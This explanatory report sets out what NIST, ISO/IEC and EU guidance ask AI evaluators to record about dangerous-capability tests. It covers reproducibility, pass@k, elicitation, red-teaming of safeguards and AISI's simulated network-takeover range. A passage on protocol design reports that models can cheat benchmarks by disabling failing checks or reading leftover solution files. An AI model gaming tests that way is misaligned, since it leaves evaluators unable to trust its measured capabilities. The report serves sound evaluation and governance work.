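# What NIST, ISO/IEC and EU guidance require testers to document about dangerous AI capabilities

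## What is a dangerous-capability test, and what would it take to reproduce one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are biological weapons and cyberattacks. The companies that develop the most advanced models run these tests, as do outside evaluators, some of them government institutes. Developers and officials use the results when deciding how widely a model should be available and what safeguards it needs (refusal training, filters and other measures meant to keep a model from giving harmful help). Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), international standards from ISO and IEC, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice all cover what testers should document. The test record is everything a tester writes down or stores about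 a test, including the settings, the raw outputs and the score.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, distinguishes a capability, which is a potential, from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs and any filtering of its output. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) adds that public harm often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. A high score is therefore evidence about part of a threat. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that the tester made a serious effort to get a high one.

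### From a quiz to a simulated break-in

The Virology Capabilities Test is among the simplest dangerous-capability tests. Virology experts wrote and reviewed questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. The tester gives the model the questions and counts the correct answers. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so the score measures practical virology knowledge that could be used for good or harm.

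Even for a quiz, readers must know the test conditions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions need images. Beam's developers used only the other 107, and they warn readers not to take the result as a score on the full test. They also used a related test on human pathogens. According to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 31% correct on that test is above the median score of expert biologists answering questions in their own areas.

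The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the test at the other end, "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a corporate network. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

The test is based on a threat in which an attacker already has a foothold in a small, weakly defended company network and directs a model to take over the rest. AISI turned this threat into a 32-step task, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. But the simulated network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI says it cannot be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system.

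A language model only produces text. To act on a network, it needs a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reuses AISI's data from this range and describes the range's protocol as nearly identical to the one in the paper's main experiment. In that experiment, the scaffold follows a common design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Once the running text passes 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model replaces the earlier turns with a summary. On the cyber tasks, the model learns whether it has finished but gets no hints about partial progress.

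Choices like these are part of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. The token budget, the amount of text a model may read and produce during one attempt, also affects performance. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. The model was still improving at that limit, so the published score is a lower bound on its ability.

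AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts. Each attempt produces a transcript, the full log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and the environment's responses. A grader (a person, a program or another model) then decides what counts as success. Grading for this range uses milestones, one for each of the 32 steps.

Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These ten attempts can yield quite different headline figures. The success rate is 30%, while average progress is 22/32, or 69%. Testers also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. With *c* successes in *n* attempts, the usual estimate is

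pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For 3 successes in 10 this gives 30% at *k* = 1 and about 92% at *k* = 5. An attacker who can try five times faces much better odds than the plain success rate suggests, and a reader who sees "92%" without the *k* will misjudge the model.

The test conditions are the model version, prompts, tools, budget, safeguards and number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues call benchmark scores "protocol-dependent" because they vary with these conditions, and they want evaluators to report performance across a range of budgets rather than just one.

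Red-teaming and uplift studies fit neither pattern. In red-teaming, people or programs make structured attempts to get past a system's safeguards or make it fail. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, so it needs human participants. NIST opened a draft on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment on 24 November 2026.

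### Three things people call "reproducible"

If someone doubted the 3 out of 10, AISI could run the range again the following week with the same staff, scaffold and model. Agreement between those results is called repeatability in metrology, the science of measurement. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *measurement repeatability* (entry 2.21) as the precision of measurements under repeatability conditions. Under entry 2.20, *repeatability condition of measurement*, these are the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with replicate measurements on the same or similar objects over a short time.

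Somebody else could instead take AISI's files and recompute the score. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls this reproducibility, which it defines as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. For an AI test, that strictly covers running the grading code over the stored transcripts, which creates no new data. If the second person restarts the scaffold and lets the model make ten fresh attempts, those attempts are new data, even if the code is identical. People who call a test reproducible "because the code is public" tend to blur this difference.

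Finally, another institute could run the test itself, with its own staff and equipment. JCGM describes a reproducibility condition as one with different locations, operators and measuring systems, and allows the systems to follow different procedures. It says a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not. JCGM's entry 2.25, *measurement reproducibility*, defines reproducibility as precision under those conditions. For AI tests, the clearest name for this is reproducibility across testers. The National Academies would call it replicability, which they define as consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data.

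| What happens | What stays the same | JCGM's term | National Academies' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tester repeats the test | Procedure, staff, equipment, place | Repeatability | Replicability (the data are new) |
| Another person recomputes the score from stored files | Data, code, conditions of analysis | Neither term applies | Reproducibility |
| Another tester carries out the test | The model and the question | Reproducibility | Replicability |

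Reproducing a test can mean recomputing its score from the existing data or running the test again, and the requirements for each are very different. The National Academies found that a study with open data and code should generally be computationally reproducible, but that even a rigorous and fully reported study may fail to replicate. A test record can contain enough detail to recompute a score but too little for a second institute to know how to run the test.

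ISO's standard on measurement accuracy helps to show why. In ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, known as ISO 5725-1, repeatability and reproducibility are the two extremes of precision. Repeatability conditions hold every influence constant and give the smallest variation; reproducibility conditions let some or all of them vary and give the largest. The underlying model splits a single result *y* into three parts:

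*y* = *m* + *B* + *e*

Here *m* is the general mean, *B* is the bias of the particular laboratory and *e* is random error. If a laboratory averages *n* results, the variance of its average is Var(*B*) + Var(*e*)/*n*, so more attempts shrink only the second term. On the network range, *e* is the random variation between attempts, and *B* is the effect of whatever one institute does differently from another, such as its scaffold or prompts. AISI cannot estimate *B* from its own attempts alone, however many it runs.

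ISO 5725-1 is an imperfect fit for dangerous-capability tests. It covers only methods that yield a single value on a continuous scale, and it assumes that each laboratory measures exactly the same item in exactly the same way. An average number of completed steps is close to such a value, but a result of "solved" is not. Two laboratories also may not be testing the same model.

### Why open-ended tests are harder to reproduce

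A multiple-choice test has a fixed set of questions and a fixed answer key. Two testers who use the same questions, prompts and model should get similar scores, although the sampling of answers can still change a score. Small changes matter when models score close together, as in the human-pathogen test that Beam's developers ran, where one percentage point separated the five leading models.

On a simulated network, the attempts diverge quickly because each command changes the state of the machines, and so what the model sees next, and because there may be several workable routes to the goal. Small differences between two set-ups, such as how a scaffold shortens a long output, can lead the model to take a different route. The National Academies point out that a laboratory study can involve hundreds or thousands of choices, many of them barely conscious, down to the size of the flask. Scaffolds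 also involve many such choices, and testers have no reason to record a setting if they don't suspect it matters.

Grading requires judgement. A program can check whether the model reached a milestone on the range, but someone first had to choose the milestones. Milestones also may not show why a model failed. On "Cooling Tower", AISI's second range, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, and AISI cautions that this does not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. Written answers with many acceptable forms are even harder to grade. Evaluators mark them against a rubric, a list of scoring criteria, and often have another model do the marking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends in its *Best Practice* document that third-party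 evaluators check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The document also accepts that evaluators may revise a rubric after seeing early outputs, and asks them to document each revision and its effect. Without that record, a second tester cannot tell how far the first tester shaped the rubric around one model's answers.

Results also vary by chance. If a model's true success rate on the range is 30% and the attempts are independent, a tester who makes ten attempts will see exactly three successes only about 27% of the time, and between one and five 92% of the time. Two institutes could report 10% and 50% without either having made a mistake. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark of simulated networks, also reports high variation between runs of current systems. Testers therefore need to define "the same result" before anyone can say whether a second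 tester obtained it. The National Academies suggest comparing the averages, the spread around them, and the likelihood that both sets of results came from one distribution, which is impossible if the first tester published only an average.

The model may also change. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some point in its training) of Mythos Preview. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 before. Those numbers alone are weak evidence of a real improvement, because two checkpoints with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never solved, so the improvement is probably real. If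 a second institute got 6 out of 10 from "Mythos Preview" without knowing which checkpoint it had, it could not tell whether the difference from AISI's earlier result came from luck, its own method or the model. Developers also withdraw models, and once a company stops serving a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has not released, outsiders can still recompute a score from saved transcripts but cannot repeat the test.

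### The three families of documents

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and its guidance on AI testing is voluntary. Its draft on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1, reached its second public version in January 2025. It is mainly for the companies that first develop a model, with a smaller role for third-party evaluators. A companion draft, NIST AI 800-2, is for people who run automated benchmarks. NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*. The responsible centre at NIST was renamed from the U.S. AI Safety Institute to CAISI and then, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, to CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "super intelligence", the term the White House now wants agencies to use.

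ISO is a federation of national standards bodies that works with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on electrotechnical subjects, including AI. Any organisation can apply their standards, whether it builds AI systems or tests them. The standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding, and most readers have to buy the text.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places legal obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a small group that builds the most advanced models. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories; xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, signatories give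 the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report), and their model evaluations must be reproducible, as the code defines that term.

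## What does NIST's misuse-risk guidance ask developers to record?

NIST AI 800-1 is guidance for companies that develop "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose AI models that perform well, or could after small changes, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. It sets out seven objectives for managing the risk of deliberate misuse. Objective 4 covers testing and Objective 7 covers disclosure. In the second draft (January 2025), NIST gives more detail on how to record capability tests than in the first (July 2024), but asks for less about red-teaming results and independent scrutiny.

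### How the guidance works

NIST's guidance sets objectives, such as measuring a model's misuse risk, and suggests practices for achieving them. Each practice comes with recommendations for carrying it out well. A documentation list gives examples of information that could show whether and how a company carried out the practice, and whether it worked.

NIST accepts that a practice may not suit every company. A developer that prefers another method can keep a similar level of documentation and explain why its method works at least as well. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer can leave items out of its records without breaking a rule.

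Under Practice 1.2, the developer writes threat profiles before any test. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, what they would try to do, how the model would help and how harm would follow. The developer also records how it chose the profiles and why it thinks they cover enough threats. For AISI's simulated network attack, the developer would record in the profile that the target is weakly defended. A second tester who didn't know this might add active defenders to make the test more realistic, and so test for a different threat.

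### Practice 4.1: capability tests

Practice 4.1 covers the capability tests a developer runs before deploying a model. For each threat profile, NIST suggests that the developer list the tasks it used, give the results and include "a representative subset" of each dataset. NIST does not say how large the subset should be or how to choose it. It also does not specify the form of the results, so a single average would satisfy the guidance, without a score for each question or a margin of error.

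Developers have good reasons to hold back some of the questions. If they publish all of them, later models may be trained on them and could then score well from memory. Some questions may also be hazardous. A subset shows a reader what kind of questions the test contains, but a second tester cannot run the same test with only part of it. For a test like AISI's range, which is one long task, it's hard to say what a representative subset would be.

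The developer also describes the method of each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it". What a reader should be able to reproduce, on a plain reading, is the evaluation. NIST does not say how close the second result should come to the first, or whether the second tester would use the developer's own files and software. It gives five examples of what to describe:

- Data collection: where the questions or tasks came from.
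- Preprocessing: what the developer did to them before the test. When Beam's developers dropped the virology questions that need images, that was preprocessing.
- Prompts: the instructions and questions, as the model received them.
- Inference parameters: the settings that control how the model produces text. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and top-p limits the choice to the most likely ones.
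- Evaluator models: any models that grade the answers.

With these five descriptions and the full set of questions, another tester could run a quiz such as the Virology Capabilities Test in much the same way. The examples are much less useful for a long task on a computer network, because they leave out the exact version of the model, the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. A token budget might count as an inference parameter, but NIST doesn't say so, and someone repeating AISI's test from these five items alone might never learn how large the budget was.

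The five items are only examples, so a developer who closely follows the phrase "enough detail to reproduce it" would record the other settings too. But a developer who records only the five can also claim to have followed the guidance, and the draft includes no test to distinguish between the two cases.

Some of NIST's recommendations for Practice 4.1 have no matching item in the documentation list. NIST tells developers to get the best performance they can from the model by adjusting prompts, improving the scaffold or training it further. It also tells them to allow for any gap between their own effort and what an attacker could put in, and to measure how far the test data overlap with the training data. A second tester would want to know how the first handled all of this, and above all how hard they tried. The only listed item that could cover it is a general request to address uncertainties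 and limitations.

### From a score to a risk

That request belongs to the last item for Practice 4.1, an analysis of how the tasks relate to the capabilities and to the misuse risks. In the cyber appendix, NIST works through a simple calculation of the kind such an analysis could contain. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long as before, so in the same period the attacker can attempt

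1 / 0.8 = 1.25

times as many attacks. If harm rises in proportion, the model adds 25% to the existing level of harm. NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be so neat. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the figure, while cheaper attacks may attract more attackers, which would raise it.

Using a test score in this calculation requires judgement. For example, someone has to decide whether a model that completes 22 of 32 steps on a range can take over a fifth of an attacker's work. Two testers could agree on the score but disagree about the risk, and without a written analysis nobody could see where their reasoning differed.

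Appendix C is a table of test characteristics whose terms developers can use in this analysis. The table below applies those terms to the two tests described earlier. NIST does not classify these tests, and they could be classified differently.

| Characteristic | Options in Appendix C | Virology Capabilities Test | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Questions and answers, with or without tools; computer environment; interaction with people; physical experiment; simulation | Questions and answers | Computer environment |
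| Grading | Known correct answers; rubric; effect on the environment | Known correct answers | Effect on the environment |
| Model's role | Works alone; helps a person | Works alone | Works alone |
| Conclusion | Absolute performance on a realistic task; performance relative to other models or people | Relative | Relative |
| Relation to misuse | Close match; safe proxy; subtask; similar capabilities; simpler task | Similar capabilities | Depends on the threat profile |

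The last row matters most for interpreting a result. A safe proxy is a harmless variant that requires the same capabilities as the dangerous task, such as making a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a weapon's. A simpler task is one that experts consider clearly easier than the misuse. Failure on a simpler task is evidence that the model could not manage the real one, but the tester learns much less from a success.

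Nobody on the range in "The Last Ones" tries to stop the model, so the range is a fair stand-in for weakly defended networks but a simpler task than attacking well-defended ones. The 3 successes in 10 would therefore be fairly direct evidence about an attacker who targets weakly defended networks, but weak evidence about one who targets well-defended networks. For this reason, the analysis NIST describes has to cover each threat profile specifically rather than "cyber capability" in general.

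### Practice 4.2: red-teaming

Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming of safeguards. NIST asks developers to describe the set-up in detail: the risks the exercise addresses, the team's assigned goal, who was on the team and what they knew, and what resources, access and time they had. It asks only for a "high-level summary" of the outcome, including how far the team succeeded and how the team interprets the result. The practice does not include the phrase "in enough detail to reproduce it".

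Suppose a developer gives five security specialists 40 hours to make a model write working malware, and they fail. Another institute then repeats the test with similar people and the same goal, access and hours. If the new team succeeds, readers can't tell from the record why the results differed. The first team may never have tried the technique that worked, or may have tried it against a stricter filter. If the new team also fails, that result is less reassuring than it looks, because both teams may have tried the same few techniques.

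A red team's failure is evidence about the attacks it tried, but a high-level summary doesn't have to list those attacks. Someone using the record could therefore run a similar exercise but would have little to compare it with.

A detailed account of how to get past a safeguard is useful to anyone who wants to do it, but developers can still write the attacks down and limit who reads them, because NIST allows them to restrict access to sensitive documentation.

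NIST's recommendations would also give a developer more to record than the list asks for. NIST suggests that the developer choose a measure of success in advance, consider testing the model both with and without safeguards, and find the lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds. Someone with direct access to a model's weights can do much more than someone who sends it messages over the internet, so a red team's failure means little unless the reader knows what access the team had. A developer that followed these recommendations would have a result for each configuration, and could summarize them all in one sentence.

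### What the biological and cyber appendices add

Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, has the most detailed advice on records in the draft. NIST adds a note on transparency to most of its advice about test methods. For question sets and assistant tasks, developers can say how they wrote the questions and checked their quality, and how closely the questions match real laboratory work. When experts judge a model's answers, developers can give the experts' backgrounds and the rubric. For comparisons with human experts, developers can state how much time the experts had for each question.

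Uplift studies get the closest attention, because people vary at least as much as models do. NIST suggests that developers report:

- how they calculated the number of participants
- how they selected them
- how much time they allowed
- how they stopped the groups from sharing information.

If participants without the model get advice from those who have it, the two groups will perform more alike, and the model will look less helpful than it is.

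Appendix D also lists the number of runs, temperature and top-p among the things a developer can share. This fills one of the gaps in Practice 4.1, though only for chemical and biological tests. NIST recommends that developers try different methods, graders and model configurations, and document the differences carefully. If results conflict, it recommends sharing them and erring on the side of caution. Such a record would show a second tester the whole spread of results, including those that look bad for the developer.

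Appendix E, on cyber misuse, is stronger on elicitation and describes a procedure for it. The evaluator sets aside some practice tasks similar to the real ones, tries different prompts and scaffolds on them, reads the transcripts to see why the model failed, and keeps the best scaffold for the real test. Using separate practice tasks stops the evaluator from tuning the scaffold to the tasks that will produce the score. Anyone repeating the test would need the final scaffold and an account of how much work went into it, since a different model might need a different scaffold.

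NIST suggests that evaluators document their main methodological decisions and report ablation experiments, in which they remove one technique at a time to see how much it contributed. NIST says these records can help people inside and outside an organisation replicate results.

NIST also suggests that evaluators document or control for the cost of cyber tests. Extra computation can allow longer reasoning, more tool use, or more attempts, of which the evaluator keeps the best. In Appendix E, NIST does not ask evaluators to record the number of attempts itself, which is a surprising omission for cyber tests because pass@k rises steeply with *k* on AISI's range.

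These appendices are worded less firmly than the main text throughout, mostly saying that organisations "can" specify or share something. The advice is also split by subject. The cyber appendix omits the advice on numbers of runs and the biological appendix omits the advice on ablations, so a developer who reads only one of them will miss advice that applies equally well to both kinds of test.

### Who gets to see the record

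Under Practice 7.1, NIST suggests that developers regularly publish transparency reports, for example with each major version of a model. The reports should include evaluation methods and results, in as much detail as the developer can disclose "without introducing risks to public safety". They should also describe safeguards, in as much detail as possible without making them ineffective.

Under Practice 7.2, the developer shares a fuller record with other developers, companies that deploy the model and others in the AI supply chain, in at least as much detail as the documentation lists contain. So the method description that is detailed enough to reproduce a test may never reach the public. The developer also keeps a summary of who received information and what types they received.

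NIST gives developers considerable room to limit what they share. A developer can adjust what it shares when details are sensitive, and can choose to share them only with national security authorities. Practice 7.2 applies only "as appropriate", and in a footnote NIST tells developers to weigh the risks of exposure against the benefits of transparency when they choose recipients and the level of detail. The passage on sensitive documentation does not define "sensitive", so a company could read it to include trade secrets. NIST does not ask developers to say what they have withheld, so an outside reader may be unable to tell whether details have been left out of a short record.

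For biological tests, NIST suggests in Appendix D that developers can publish their general approach to threat profiles, broad categories of attacker and how they put together expert panels. It advises care with detailed threat scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios and information about specific pathogens. Export controls and the rules on dangerous biological research may restrict publication further. An outsider might therefore see a model's score on a biology test but not the details that show how much risk the score implies.

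Under Practice 6.3, NIST also suggests that developers write a summary "for internal use" of the possible limitations of their evaluations and of any errors they have found in their own disclosures. A second tester would probably learn more from that summary than from the public report.

### What changed between the two drafts

NIST's July 2024 draft already used the phrase "in enough detail to reproduce it". The January 2025 version kept the phrase and changed the text around it.

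| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of documentation | Sharing with the public or selected parties | Internal record-keeping or external sharing |
| Capability test results (4.1) | Not in the list | In the list |
| Method (4.1) | Enough detail to reproduce the evaluation | The same, with five examples |
| Comparison with an existing model (4.1) | Which evaluations showed that the models were comparable, and how they may differ | No separate item |
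| Red-team results (4.2) | Results at varying levels of access, and a summary of the team's strategies | High-level summary, with the team's own feedback |
| Recipients of detailed records (7.2) | Independent of the developer's work on the model, and able to disclose failings publicly | Others in the supply chain, as appropriate |

The revised guidance recommends a more specific record of capability tests. For red-teaming, it adds some items, including the team's level of access, but drops the summary of strategies and the breakdown of results by access, which a second team could have used most.

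As the first row shows, NIST's 2024 definition described documentation as something a developer could share. Under the 2025 definition, a developer can keep it entirely for internal use, though NIST still recommends, in Objective 7, sharing it.

The change in who receives the records may matter even more. In 2024, NIST wanted detailed records to go to people with the independence and power to hold a developer to account. The 2025 version of Practice 7.2 is meant to advance the science of AI safety, and the recipients it names include the developer's competitors and customers. Objective 7 still lists accountability as an aim, but the draft no longer specifies who should hold developers to account.

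The 2025 draft also omits NIST's 2024 request that developers address the possibility that their evaluation tasks were harder than real misuse. A model could fail such tasks and still be dangerous. The 2025 request to address "uncertainties and limitations" covers this in principle, but a developer could satisfy it without mentioning task difficulty.

### Did NIST act on the comments?

According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society gave feedback on the first draft. NIST responded by adding Appendix C and the two appendices on biological and cyber risks, among other changes, so much of the advice on recording tests is new in the second draft.

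Five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), writing in their own names, asked NIST to recommend that developers validate their model evaluations (Schuett, Williams et al., 2024). NIST partly did so. It now suggests that developers compare test results with how people actually use similar models after release, and check some biological tests against uplift studies. But NIST does not ask for the results of these checks in any of its documentation items.

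Schuett and colleagues wanted fuller transparency reports, and NIST added post-deployment evaluations to these. They also wanted companies to report certain information directly to the government. In the second draft, sharing with national security authorities appears mainly as a way to limit wider disclosure, and consulting the government about sensitive biological findings is optional. NIST did not adopt their proposal that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case would have required developers to explain how each test result supports the decision to release a model.

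The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), by contrast, wanted NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. NIST did not add the label, but it now says in a footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully given the current state of the science. The footnote is fair to developers, but it also gives those who document little an easy explanation.

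On elicitation, the first draft told developers to test systems that were "reasonably optimized" for the task. It also cited work by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, on measuring how much enhancements made after training improve a model. The second draft gives more guidance on eliciting performance, especially in Appendix E, but its main documentation list still has no entry for the effort put into elicitation.

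In its comments on the second draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a US civil liberties group, says NIST took up several themes from its earlier comments, but warns that vague or high-level documentation can easily fail to serve its purpose. It asks NIST to state the purpose of each document it recommends, because a record for internal use needs a different form from one for outsiders. The group does not single out the red-teaming summary, but its criticism applies there too. A summary is enough to tell the public that an exercise took place, but it is nearly useless to another team trying to check the result.

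In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025; AISI is the US AI Safety Institute), the Center for AI Policy asks NIST to clarify which documentation developers should share beyond their public reports. Each developer currently decides what is appropriate to share. The group also wants companies to decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. In 2024, NIST asked developers to document such thresholds, but it dropped that item in 2025. Without a recorded threshold, a reader cannot tell whether a developer decided what score was acceptable before or after seeing the result.

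The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), agrees that some biological information should go only to a limited group. It adds that anyone holding this information needs appropriate cybersecurity, because a collection of sensitive findings would attract attackers. This requirement limits reproducibility, since a small institute that cannot meet the security standard may not get the record.

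The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned NIST in 2024 that developers might feel pressure to confirm a red team's findings with dangerous laboratory work. It welcomes the second draft's preference for safe proxy tasks, but wants NIST to recommend outright that developers not run realistic tests with dangerous pathogens. If the centre is right, some results are too dangerous to reproduce directly. A second tester would have to repeat a harmless version, and would depend on the first tester's written reasons for thinking it a good substitute.

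As far as the public record shows, NIST has not answered these comments with a new draft. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025. A year later, NIST's web page for the document, *Guidelines* (2024), still listed only the second public draft. This is weak evidence, because NIST had not updated the page since January 2025 and the expired call for comments was still there. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the guidance as an active initiative as of August 2025 but does not mention a final version. As of December 2026, NIST AI 800-1 is most safely described as an unfinished draft that developers are free to follow in whole or in part.

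## What does NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks add?

NIST AI 800-2 covers several settings that the examples in NIST's misuse-risk guidance omit, including the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts. It is about automated benchmark evaluations, in which a tester gives a model a set of tasks and a program or another model scores the results. These include quizzes such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and also AISI's network range if a program checks the milestones.

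NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems, and its practices are preliminary. NIST's web list of AI news showed no later version on 15 November 2026, though the list is not exhaustive. NIST AI 200-2, an evaluation framework that NIST (2026) opened for comment in August, is a separate document.

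In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice document, which builds on the NIST draft and is mainly for third-party evaluators. The Network's members are government bodies from nine countries and the EU. NIST (2026) said in February that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected NIST's own work, including the draft. The two documents are therefore not independent, and where they agree, it's safer to count one widely backed opinion than two separate ones.

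### Nine practices in three stages

The draft contains nine practices, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a submission from a small standards group. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites most of them by number. Practice 2.2 appears to be about writing the test software, which the Network's document covers at the same point.

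| Stage | Practice | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 1.1 | Defines what the evaluation is for |
| | 1.2 | Selects benchmarks that suit the objective |
| Running the test | 2.1 | Designs the protocol |
| | 2.2 | Writes the code |
| | 2.3 | Runs the test and tracks results |
| | 2.4 | Looks for bugs |
| Reporting | 3.1 | Analyses the results and quantifies uncertainty |
| | 3.2 | Shares details and data |
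| | 3.3 | Makes qualified claims |

At the first stage, evaluators write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that they also document whether each benchmark measures that thing directly or is only a proxy for it. For example, a virology quiz is a proxy for the ability to help with a biological weapon, and the record should show that the tester knew this.

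Under Practice 1.1, NIST notes that high-stakes risk assessments may measure best-case or worst-case behaviour instead of the average. In a dangerous-capability test, the model's best performance is usually the worst case for the public. The score depends on which of these the test is meant to measure, so testers should record that objective along with the score.

### Designing the protocol

A test's protocol sets out which questions to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. Practice 2.1 lists four principles: results should be comparable across models, conditions should resemble real use, costs should stay under control, and evaluators should optimize the model's performance where the objective calls for it. Optimizing performance is NIST's term for elicitation.

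These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt looks fair, but the prompt may suit one model and hold back another. The Network says testers should score outputs with the same rubrics and graders for all models, but can vary the prompts and settings used to generate those outputs when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A second tester therefore needs the first tester's rubric and grader, but has some freedom over prompts. If the second tester changes them and gets a higher score, the first tester's record must be detailed enough to show where the two set-ups differed.

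NIST also wants evaluators to document the protocol's settings, and it discusses sensitivity analyses, in which evaluators vary a setting to see how much the score changes. One setting is the number of trials per question, which NIST presents as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Another is internet access, which, according to Smith, NIST considers particularly consequential because a model that can search the web may find the answers there.

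Besides looking up answers, models can cheat by disabling failing checks in the test software or finding solution files left in the test environment, according to the Network. Evaluators can limit cheating by blocking internet access where the task doesn't need it and having another model scan the transcripts for signs of it. They should document any problem they find, decide whether to rerun the affected part and record the fix. Suppose one institute leaves the internet on and a model finds a published solution, while a second institute turns the internet off and gets a much lower score. Without a record of that setting, people could easily attribute the difference to chance.

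### Tests of AI agents

NIST's draft covers AI agents as well as plain question-and-answer tests. An agent is a model in a scaffold that carries out a task by itself, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's range. The Box Commons singles out the draft's coverage of agents for praise, noting that NIST treats the scaffold as one of the protocol's settings, along with limits on tokens, time and cost, and the stopping conditions for open-ended tasks.

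Stopping conditions are easy to overlook. AISI let each attempt run to 100 million tokens. Another team could truthfully report the same token budget but end an attempt once the model had made no progress for an hour. That would save money but cut off any attempt that was about to recover.

The scaffold is harder to describe. A written description is unlikely to include every choice in the code, such as what the scaffold does when a command hangs, so a second tester who wants the same scaffold needs the code.

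### Which records should testers keep?

The Network is much more specific about records than NIST is in its misuse-risk guidance. Its members consider summary statistics insufficient and want evaluators to keep full logs, with enough information about the set-up to interpret them later.

| What to keep | How it helps a second tester |
|---|---|
| Task logs, with inputs, outputs and the environment's responses | Shows what the model did, and allows rescoring |
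| Grader logs, where a model does the grading | Reveals grading mistakes |
| Model version | Identifies the checkpoint to ask for |
| Provider, and any known details of how it serves the model | Helps to explain differences between copies of the same model |
| Code commit hash | Identifies the exact version of the test software |
| Inference settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | Allows the same settings on the second run |
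| Prompt templates | Gives the exact wording of the instructions |
| Scoring configuration, including how trials combine into a score | Allows the same calculation |
| Safeguards on or off, with the reason | Helps to separate refusal from inability |
| Each elicitation change, with its reason and effect | Shows how the tester arrived at the final set-up |

A commit hash is a string of characters that identifies one saved version of a body of code. Anyone with access to the code can use the hash to find the exact version of the scaffold and grading program the tester used. If the code is private, the hash mostly helps the original tester.

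The provider matters because companies may serve the same model in different ways. One may allow a shorter context (the amount of text the model can take into account at once). Another may quantise the model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. The Network warns that these versions can differ materially in capability. It advises evaluators to run a few questions before the full test and check that the results are broadly in line with published scores.

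A model can give different outputs under identical settings, even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests into batches. The Network therefore recommends running several trials per question and recording how many were run.

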